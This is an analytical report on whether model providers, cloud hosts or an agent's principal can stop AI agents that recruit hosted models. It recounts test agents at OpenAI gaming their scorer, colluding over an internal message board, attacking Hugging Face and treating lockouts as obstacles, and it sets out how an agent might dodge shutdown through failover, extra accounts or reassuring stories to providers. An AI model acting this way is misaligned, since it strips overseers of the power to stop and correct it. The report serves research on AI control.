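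### An error that means stop

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it does something consequential, such as sending sensitive data or deleting files. If the system blocks a conversation, the caller receives error 403 with the code "misalignment_policy_violation", which lets software tell the block apart from an outage. OpenAI tells developers to stop all actions in that conversation and not to retry automatically. OpenClaw follows this instruction and holds queued messages until a person has reviewed the problem.

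OpenAI can enforce the block only on its own service. Whether another company's model takes over depends on the agent's program, and one that uses LiteLLM's general fallback list might well treat the 403 like any other error and switch to the next model. The block therefore works as an off switch for OpenAI's model, but it can't force the agent to stop the rest of its work.

The system also has gaps. OpenAI says it covers requests to Astra through the Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces, that use certain methods of continuing a conversation. It checks the agent's work while the agent keeps running, so a harmful action may already be complete when the block takes effect.

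In the consultancy's case, OpenAI would probably see nothing wrong, because the research agent's requests to GPT-6 Astra never include the order to stop. If Astra were the agent's own model and had the order in its conversation, OpenAI would be much more likely to notice that the agent had ignored it.

### The odds with five providers

Suppose an agent can use models from five providers, and each provider stops its model in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If any one model is enough for the task, all five providers have to act, and the chance that they do is:

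0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If the task needs all five models, one stop is enough. The task continues only if every provider fails, so the chance of stopping it is:

1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

The same five switches therefore fail about four times in ten when the agent needs only one of the models, and once in 100,000 when it needs all five. To stop the agent 90% of the time in the first case, each provider would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

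Most real tasks fall between the two. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Suppose the research agent has three models that can summarise papers and two that can check statistics, and it needs one of each. The work stops if all three summarisers are cut off or both checkers are:

1 − (1 − 0.9³) × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.95

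Cutting off both checkers has an 81% chance of success, compared with 73% for cutting off all three summarisers. Someone with time for only one has a better chance by targeting the part of the job with the fewest substitutes.

These figures all depend on the assumption that the providers succeed or fail independently, which is unrealistic. An operation that fools one provider is likely to fool the others. Suppose 90% of operations are easy to spot, and each provider stops them with probability 0.99. The other 10% are well disguised, and each provider stops them with probability 0.09. Each provider still stops 90% of operations overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now:

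0.9 × 0.99⁵ + 0.1 × 0.09⁵ ≈ 0.86

The chance that at least one succeeds is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.01⁵) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.91⁵) ≈ 0.94

Providers tend to succeed or fail together at cutting off an agent. If the agent needs only one model, all of them must succeed, and this correlation raises the chance of stopping it from 0.59 to 0.86. If the task needs every model, one provider's success is enough, and the correlation lowers the chance from 0.99999 to 0.94. A research agent that has only ignored an order to stop is among the well-disguised cases.

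Providers are more likely to cut off an agent if they share information about it. Sharing matters most with failover, where the agent switches providers only after a refusal and so reaches them one at a time. If each provider takes two days to notice and block the agent, five providers take ten days. The total falls to three days if the first provider warns the other four and they block the agent within a day. There seem to be no published figures on how quickly one company's warning leads to a ban at another.

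The calculation also assumes that all five providers are equally good at stopping an agent. An operator who can choose will look for the weakest one, as Zhipu did when it left Fable for models with weaker safeguards. The developer of the life-science platform had the software send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude.

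If four providers each have a 0.9 chance of stopping the model they host and a fifth has only a 0.2 chance, the chance of stopping all five models is about 0.13, assuming the outcomes are independent. Even if they are not, it cannot exceed 0.2, the weakest provider's own chance. If one of the five is an open-weight model on the agent's own server, the chance is zero.

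## The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026, and copies the developer cannot switch off

A provider that withdraws a model from everyone doesn't have to find the fraudulent accounts first. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. It was complying with a US government order that concerned only foreign nationals.

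According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released on 9 June and run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's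 foreign employees.

### From the order to the first refusal

The best evidence of when Fable 5 stopped is a log kept by the software developer Willison (2026), whose script sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records the time of Anthropic's status notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records the time of Amazon's.

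| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended access |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 9:57 p.m. | Willison's script gets its last answer |
| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic refuses the script's next request |

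For this account, the enforcement delay was about 4 hours and 37 minutes, roughly twelve times the longest delay before a deleted Google key stopped working. At one request a minute, the consultancy's research agent could have collected another 277 summaries from Fable 5 after the order arrived.

Anthropic probably spent part of that time deciding how to comply, since the directive took effect at once and gave no specific details of the government's concern. The last 67 minutes are harder to explain that way, because Anthropic had already announced that it had suspended the model when Willison received his last answer. A customer who relied on the status page would have believed the model was off more than an hour too early.

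Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so one account is a small sample, and others may have lost access earlier or later. Willison's published log also ends at the first refusal. As with the deleted Google keys, one refusal can't prove that every server had stopped.

It isn't possible to tell whether the copies on other companies' clouds stopped at the same time. Amazon's notice came half an hour before Willison lost access, but it gives no time for the first failed request on Bedrock. Google and Microsoft don't seem to have published any times. Both lost the models, since Anthropic promised on 30 June to re-enable access on all three clouds.

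Customers of the gateways then lost access too. In Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, the web-hosting company told its customers that it had cut off Fable 5 for everyone and didn't know if the model would return. Netlify, which runs a similar gateway, posted a notice about failing requests at 4:25 a.m. the next day, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), but the failures could have begun hours before. Netlify marked the incident "resolved" on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back, so a program relying on that status would have wrongly concluded that the model was available again.

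### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic says it disabled the models for all customers because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An API key identifies only an organisation, so Anthropic can't tell who wrote a request or what that person's nationality is.

Checking passports when customers open an account wouldn't have solved the problem either. Suppose the consultancy employs nine Americans and a Canadian, and its agent saves Fable 5's summaries in a folder that all ten can read. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that export rules can extend to foreign employees who use a model indirectly, including through an autonomous agent. Anthropic can't know who reads the folder, even though the consultancy might.

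A provider can distinguish callers only by what it can observe, such as the account, the API key, the model and the internet address. If an order restricts access by some other criterion, the provider has to cut off too many people or too few, and a company facing export law will choose too many. Mythos 5 was easier to restore selectively because Anthropic already knew its few users. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return for a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off for everyone.

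The withdrawal also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems, and it probably kept little from attackers. Anthropic later tested the Amazon researchers' examples on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

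Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so anyone who needed its full abilities had no equal substitute. The withdrawal makes more sense as a precaution against those abilities spreading than as a response to the flaws in the report. However, Anthropic said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

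*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people outside the company saw the order as further punishment in a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing Mythos as too dangerous for a broad release. Customers whose work depended on Fable 5 lost access to it regardless of the motive, and their own conduct played no part in the decision.

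### The replacement in the error message

Anthropic refused Willison's request with error 404, the code for something that doesn't exist, and the text "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." Access to all of Anthropic's other models continued. The account was in good standing and the key still worked, so a program could resume by naming a different model in its next request.

Failover software could switch to Opus 4.8 automatically if its owner had listed that model as a backup. A recruiting agent might not need the list, because it runs on a language model that can read the error message and follow its suggestion, provided that the agent's program lets it choose the model. The suggestion is useful to most customers, but it could also help an agent keep running when someone is trying to stop it.

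Withdrawing a model affects more customers than any of the provider's other controls, but it may interrupt each customer less than revoking their key would. The June withdrawal removed two models and left the next best available through the same account. Opus 4.8 would have summarized battery papers nearly as well for the research agent, but an agent looking for subtle flaws in an operating system would have lost much more. Withdrawal therefore limits what an agent can do with hosted models, but the agent can continue any work that the remaining models can handle.

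Some customers may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig singles out programs that automatically adopt the latest model. It advises companies to check their aliases, which are names that can point to different models over time, and to check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model. A consultancy that wants its agent to avoid a particular model has to check the same settings, because the model named in the agent's program may not be the one that handles its requests.

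The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July, more than 18 days after Willison lost access. Customers of the three clouds waited a little longer. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) describes how other Claude models went on general sale on Microsoft's AI platform during the suspension, so Anthropic's other business with the clouds had continued.

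Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had replaced its broadest control with its narrowest, blocking single responses. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Zheng (2026) recommends in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that Vercel's customers set up fallbacks for the same purpose.

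### "No kill switch" on classified networks

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in one evening. Two months earlier, it had told a federal appeals court that it had no way to switch off Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, which Anthropic does not control.

The filing is part of a dispute over what the military may do with Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Newsday says the designation is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic calls its use against the company illegal retaliation.

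Axios reports that Anthropic argued in its April filing that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company can't see how it is used, has no technical means to control it and has no kill switch. According to Newsday, Anthropic also said it couldn't manipulate the model there. If so, Anthropic's staff can't watch the requests, refuse one or change the model while it runs. The company also pointed out that the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it.

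The Pentagon argues that Anthropic involves itself improperly in how the military uses its technology in sensitive operations. This doesn't quite contradict the filing, because a company with no access to a running copy can still influence it beforehand through training. A model trained to refuse certain requests will go on refusing them on any server. The company can also decline to supply the next version. Testing before deployment should reveal most refusals, though it can't cover every situation in which a soldier might use the model.

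Anthropic had a strong reason to tell the court that it lacked a kill switch, because having one would have supported the Pentagon's claim. The statement is still plausible, because classified networks are separate from the public internet and it would be strange for a military to risk letting a supplier turn off software on them.

The courts had split by the time of the filing. A California judge ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case, and the administration removed its labels in response. The appeals court in Washington, however, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so Anthropic could keep working with other government agencies but couldn't take new Pentagon contracts. The Washington court scheduled a hearing for 19 May, and Anthropic was still challenging the designation in mid-June, according to Kahn. This may have changed since.

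Whoever runs the servers can still switch off the classified copies. This is close to ideal for the Pentagon, which is also the principal of any agent it runs there, because it can stop the model without relying on a supplier and doesn't have to worry that a supplier will stop it in the middle of an operation. However, the developer cannot act as a second line of defence.

### Who sees the requests, and who can refuse them

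The same division applies, in a milder form, to ordinary cloud customers. The company that operates the servers receives the requests, keeps any records and decides whether to answer. On Amazon Bedrock that company is AWS, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access to Fable 5.

AWS also looks for misuse there. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores all requests to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, along with the answers, for up to 30 days and scans them with software. AWS employees may read what the software flags. AWS doesn't share the stored text with the model's developer. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

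The email goes to the address on the AWS account. If the research agent had opened that account itself, it would receive AWS's questions and could write a reasonable answer about battery recycling.

Anthropic could see more of what happened on Bedrock when Fable 5 first went on sale. Customers then had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could call the model. AWS explained that this let it keep their data and share it with the model's developer, and that Anthropic required 30 days of storage and human review. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker and become a "passthrough". The present rules address that objection, but a thief who spreads work across Anthropic's own API and Bedrock now leaves records with two companies, and neither can read the other's.

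For many models nobody keeps such records. AWS's *Data retention* states that the rules for Claude models older than Fable 5 haven't changed, and a customer can choose a mode in which AWS neither stores requests nor shares them with the developer. AWS can still cut that customer off, but neither company can check past requests for a pattern of misuse.

On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, by contrast, Anthropic operates Claude, and Microsoft supplies the login, the billing and the customer's access controls. Customers can have Claude run on Microsoft's servers or on Anthropic's. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Anthropic is the seller and operator in both cases, and Anthropic confirms in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it operates the model even on Microsoft's hardware.

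Anthropic can therefore look for misuse on Foundry itself. According to InfoQ (2026), automatic safeguards can send content to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team for review, even if the customer chose Microsoft's servers. InfoQ also quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. Claude is an exception on Microsoft's platform. Microsoft hosts the other models sold through its pay-per-use API and processes the data, as AWS does on Bedrock.

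Google can refuse customers of the Claude service it operates itself, but it is less clear how Google and Anthropic divide the work of detecting misuse.

| Where Claude runs | Who can look for misuse | Who can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud, service run by Google | Google, with Anthropic's role unclear | Google |
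| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, and presumably Microsoft through the customer's login |
| Classified Pentagon networks | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |

The table omits the customer, though customers of every commercial service can also revoke their own credentials and read their own programs' records.

Either of two companies can probably stop a request on Foundry. But a hacking group that Anthropic bans from its own API can keep using Claude through an AWS account until AWS detects the group or acts on a warning from Anthropic.

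The cloud company's control can also help a customer. Bedrock now serves OpenAI's commercial models as well as Anthropic's. If both models the research agent recruits are available there, the consultancy can buy them and cut them off through one AWS account instead of dealing with two developers.

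## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: the operator's switch compared with an outside host's

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI ran the agents and could stop them outright, while Hugging Face could only block them from its own systems. Even so, Hugging Face shut them out six days before OpenAI began stopping its tests.

The comparison with recruited models is limited because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models and used Hugging Face only as a host for data and accounts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they can't rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI names only its own models in its technical report. Neither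 account describes an agent calling another company's model.

The agents may have been able to recruit a hosted model on someone else's account. On 12 July they took dozens of API keys for outside services from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI doesn't identify the services, but a key for a hosted model would have let them do this.

OpenAI developed and operated the agents' models and was also the agents' principal, so it didn't need another company's help to switch them off. The consultancy in the earlier examples depends on two outside companies for part of its agent's work.

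### Twelve hundred agents and a test of hacking

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. There are 198 tasks that none of its models has ever solved, and some of them are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another through Artifactory, an internal store they all downloaded software from. They used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

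Most of the agents were looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the message board.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which had an API key stolen in March, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates their investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with them and could redact non-public information. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, so their counts are best read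 as estimates.

### The warning in June

| Date, 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Investigates an alert about the agents and lets the test run continue | |
| 7 July | Resumes hacking tests after a security incident | |
| 11–13 July | Doesn't know that its agents are attacking Hugging Face | Locks the agents out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Receives another alert and begins stopping the test runs | |
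| 20 July | Finishes blocking new runs and contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 25 July | Stops all training and use of the main model | |
| 29 July | Shuts down a further version from the same model family | |

OpenAI received its first alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

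That advice is easier to understand because the test was supposed to involve hacking. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs OpenAI launched later.

The decision to resume testing may have mattered more. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a new copy with some of the security holes closed, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, with agents still assigned impossible tasks and still able to look for another way out through a shared service. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

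### When Hugging Face's lockout took effect

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection and response to "earlier this week". Wijk and colleagues date the lockout to 13 July, which fits Hugging Face's later account and the agents' transcripts, but don't give an hour.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and agents were still copying data at 00:54 on 13 July. If the lockout came between then and the end of that day, it took effect 44 to 67 hours after the first leak. OpenAI took at least three times as long to begin stopping its test runs, which it did at 17:37 on 19 July, 205 hours after the first leak.

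11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face might have responded faster on a weekday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The attack had weakened before the lockout. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once. By the end of that morning, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed the agents, because they had not discussed running out of budget together. The remaining agents continued the attack and were still copying Hugging Face's source code 23 hours later.

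On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems, which led OpenAI to suspect that both companies were investigating the same attack.

A few days earlier, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI's staff.

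### What the host could not stop

Hugging Face could refuse requests, replace credentials and repair its own systems. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's workspace that they had taken over. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so Hugging Face couldn't stop any of them.

Some agents carried on after losing access. One attributed an error to an overloaded service in its written reasoning and proposed waiting until the service recovered. Another posted on the message board that a Hugging Face credential no longer worked. Like failover software, the agents treated a refusal as a sign that one route had closed, not as an order to stop.

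Hugging Face also didn't know whom to ask for help. When it disclosed the attack, it couldn't tell whether the agents used a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI's Artifactory address appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, but the companies didn't make the connection until 20 July.

Providers' filters hindered Hugging Face's investigation, although the attacking agents had run without such filters. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with hosted AI models, but the filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers.

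Other hosts were also involved. In its statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) counts four accounts on four outside services, and says the agents used one as a relay and another for storage. Hugging Face had no control over the storage account, and the agents' files were still publicly accessible there when OpenAI began removing them, about a week after the lockout.

The lockout at Hugging Face did not protect OpenAI either, because it did not remove material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found that material and used it to regain administrator access.

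### What OpenAI did not know

As the agents' principal, OpenAI knew it had told each agent to use only one particular software flaw. It also had the agents' written reasoning, which an outside host doesn't see. In that reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task.

But OpenAI wasn't watching closely enough. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely tracking agents' logs was basic practice, especially for a company at the frontier.

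OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. Staff must also act on an alert for it to stop anything, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the run continue.

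Responders took the 19 July alert more seriously but still needed time to investigate it. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents also created an administrator account, which OpenAI deleted about eight hours later. Three minutes before the shutdown began, agents solved one of the hacking tasks that OpenAI had assigned them.

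OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. It had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. But OpenAI says all training and inference (running the trained model) for the main model ended on 25 July, and doesn't explain the two-day difference. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. That checkpoint had been handling little traffic, which may be why OpenAI found it late.

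### The 35-second halt

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its own jobs. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It would have been useful on 19 July, once OpenAI had decided to stop the runs.

The 35 seconds cover only enforcement delay, because they begin with the order. In its August technical report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the time from the system's finding to the last output is:

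30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes

The halt accounts for about 1% of that time, and the total excludes any time before the monitoring system notices the problem. The rule about pausing probably matters more than the speed of the halt, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. If a similar rule had applied to the alert on 27 June, the responders would have struggled to justify their decision, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

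The figure applies to one job at a time, so someone still has to identify every job that needs stopping. OpenAI said in August that it was developing tools to find evaluations by type of agent, workload or task and halt them. These would help with a group of 1,200 agents if the company's records list all of them.

Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what its agents have already done elsewhere. The agents had left software running on Hugging Face's servers, and the credentials they had stolen would keep working until someone replaced them. If OpenAI had halted every agent on the evening of 11 July, it would have prevented the later thefts, but Hugging Face would still have had to replace its credentials and rebuild the affected machines.

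## Can the provider's switch replace the principal's?

OpenAI could stop its own agents without asking anyone, because it ran them and they were working for it. The consultancy can unplug its research agent, but Anthropic and OpenAI run the two models that the agent recruits. If the agent ignored an order to stop, and the consultancy had no working switch of its own, could it rely on those two companies' switches instead?

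### Corrigibility and recruited models

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the properties an agent needs for its programmers to be able to correct it. A corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, their attempts to change it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to shut the system down as the system grows, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

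They then looked for a goal that would produce this behaviour in a simple agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which scores every outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. U(N) is the score for its normal work, and U(S) is the score for shutting down safely. If pressing the button simply switches the agent from U(N) to U(S), the agent will try to prevent the press when it expects a higher score from working, and try to cause the press when it expects a higher score from shutting down.

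One proposed remedy, called utility indifference, adds a correction *f*:

U = U(N) if nobody presses the button

U = U(S) + f if somebody does

f = expected U(N) without a press − expected U(S) with a press

The correction makes the two cases equally good in expectation, so the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a button press. Unfortunately, it also won't give up any utility to keep its helpers under control. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not give up even the smallest amount of utility to make the machines halt when someone presses the button, because *f* compensates it for any harm from a failed shutdown.

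The same reasoning applies to recruiting. Suppose the research agent can reach Claude through the consultancy's account or through one it opens itself, and using its own would save a cent. The agent would open its own account if it had utility indifference, even though the consultancy couldn't close that account. Another version of the technique avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

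Today's agents run on language models and have no explicit utility function, so the proof doesn't predict what the research agent would do. But it raises a practical question about how much inconvenience an agent should accept to keep its helpers stoppable. Soares and colleagues leave the answer open, but they point out that "at all costs" would be wrong, because the agent could then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

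The rule about new agents makes more sense if it covers models the research agent recruits as well as those it creates, because the consultancy cares whether the work continues, whoever trained the model that does it. The research agent didn't create Claude, so a narrower reading would let it recruit models that its principal had no way to cut off. Claude also serves many other customers, so stopping a recruited model can only mean stopping its work for this agent. When ordered to stop, a corrigible recruiting agent would send no more requests, cancel its background jobs and schedules, and tell the consultancy about any accounts it had opened.

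Recruiting a hosted model such as Claude also has an advantage for control, because an outside company can refuse the helper's requests. No model provider could have done so if the agent had written its own helper and run it on a rented machine.

Soares and colleagues would not count a provider's off switch as corrigibility. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, and compare it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They are right about how to design a system, but people still need a way to shut down one that is already causing harm.

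### The case for the provider's switch

The best argument for relying on the provider has four premises:

1. The provider can refuse requests without the agent's cooperation.
2. The provider sees all the traffic to its model.
3. The agent cannot easily disable the provider's controls.
4. The recruited model cannot act without requests.

If these are all true, the provider can find and end the agent's use of the hosted model without the agent's cooperation. This is attractive to a principal whose agent might lie about having stopped. The agent may be able to interfere with a switch on the consultancy's own server, but it can't interfere with Anthropic's servers.

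The premise about refusing requests is the most secure, because a provider that runs the servers can refuse any request without the agent's consent. But each provider can refuse only requests to the models it serves.

The premise about traffic is much weaker. Anthropic doesn't receive the requests that Amazon serves on Bedrock, and an agent with several accounts can make its requests appear to come from several customers. Even a provider that receives every request won't see the principal's order to stop, because the agent doesn't pass it on.

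The agent would find it hard to disable Anthropic's controls, since breaking into a provider is much harder than editing a file on its own machine. But it doesn't need to disable a control that it can avoid by using another key or another model. It could also try to influence the people who operate the control. *Human Control* (2023) describes a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. An agent that answers a provider's questions about suspicious use with a reassuring story has weakened the switch.

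With ordinary API calls, a recruited model runs only when it receives a request. Background jobs and scheduled sessions can continue without new requests, but the provider can end those too. The larger problem is that the recruiting agent doesn't need the provider's permission to keep running and may be able to finish the job without the recruited model.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that the provider *can* stop its model from working for the agent. The consultancy needs the provider to do so when the consultancy wants it, and none of the premises connects Anthropic's decisions to the consultancy's wishes.

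### Six requirements

The provider's switch could replace the principal's only if it met six requirements. The principal must be able to trigger it for any reason. The switch must reach every helper, act in time, keep the helpers off, and leave unrelated work alone. It must also handle tasks left half done.

The requirement about reasons matters most. The consultancy might want the battery survey stopped because the client has cancelled, the budget has run out, or a manager has noticed that the agent is reading about the wrong kind of battery. It might simply have changed its mind. The survey is lawful and breaks none of Anthropic's rules, so Anthropic has no reason of its own to stop it. A provider enforces its own policy and may not know that a principal wants something different.

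The consultancy could ask Anthropic to cut off the agent's access. If the agent is using the consultancy's account, the consultancy can revoke the key itself. If the agent is using somebody else's account, Anthropic has to decide whether to cut off a customer at a stranger's request. It should hesitate, since a competitor could make the same request about an agent that was doing what its principal wanted. Because Anthropic has to protect customers from malicious complaints, a principal with a genuine complaint can't rely on the provider's switch.

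Providers also stop work that a principal wants to continue. Anthropic suspended Belo's accounts by mistake, but stopping the work is sometimes right. The people behind the GTG-1002 hacking campaign were their agents' principals, and they would not have switched the agents off to protect the companies they were attacking. Anthropic's policy protected those companies, so the principal's switch can't replace the provider's either.

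The provider's switch also can't stop every helper if the agent has recruited models from more than one company. Whether a stop comes in time depends on how quickly the agent can do lasting harm. An extra day wastes some money if the agent is only summarising published papers, but an extra minute may be too long if it is sending out confidential files. Either way, a provider that sees no broken rule won't act until somebody reports the problem.

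Cutting off an agent's access is easier than keeping it cut off, because the agent can return with a new account and a monthly spending cap resets by itself. The duty to report broken safety measures would help with a corrigible agent, which would tell its principal if it still had a working key after a shutdown order. The provider can't rely on such a report from an agent that is trying to keep its access.

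Whether a stop spares unrelated work depends on the control, and revoking a key is the safest choice if no other program uses it.

Half-finished tasks are a problem for any off switch. Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for an agent that has started constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery immediately could endanger people nearby, but taking the unfinished building apart could require part of the agent to stay active for hours or days. Similarly, an agent stopped while moving a client's records between two databases may leave some in both and others in neither. The provider doesn't know which records have moved, so it can't choose a safe moment to refuse the next request.

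Cutting off only one helper may make the result worse. If OpenAI cuts the agent off from its statistics checker and Anthropic doesn't act, the agent may keep using Claude's summaries and deliver a survey with unchecked figures. The consultancy could avoid this with a separate program that the agent can't edit and that marks the survey as incomplete whenever a helper stops responding.

### When the principal owns the account

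The consultancy can own the accounts and revoke the agent's keys whenever it likes, without having to give either company a reason.

This solves the most serious problem, because the party that knows about the order to stop can now act on it. It also avoids the delay while a provider investigates and decides. The consultancy can choose when to act, for instance after the current batch of records has moved.

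The provider's switch hasn't replaced the principal's in this arrangement, because the consultancy still makes the decision. The principal's switch runs on the provider's servers, though, so the principal has to wait for them to act.

The switch also works only while the agent keeps to the consultancy's accounts. A firewall and a gateway can force it to do so, as long as the agent can't change their settings. Otherwise, owning the accounts reduces how much the consultancy has to trust the agent, but the consultancy still relies on the agent not to recruit a model through an account that its principal can't close. Soares and colleagues place a similar requirement on new agents, but here it applies to helpers that already exist.

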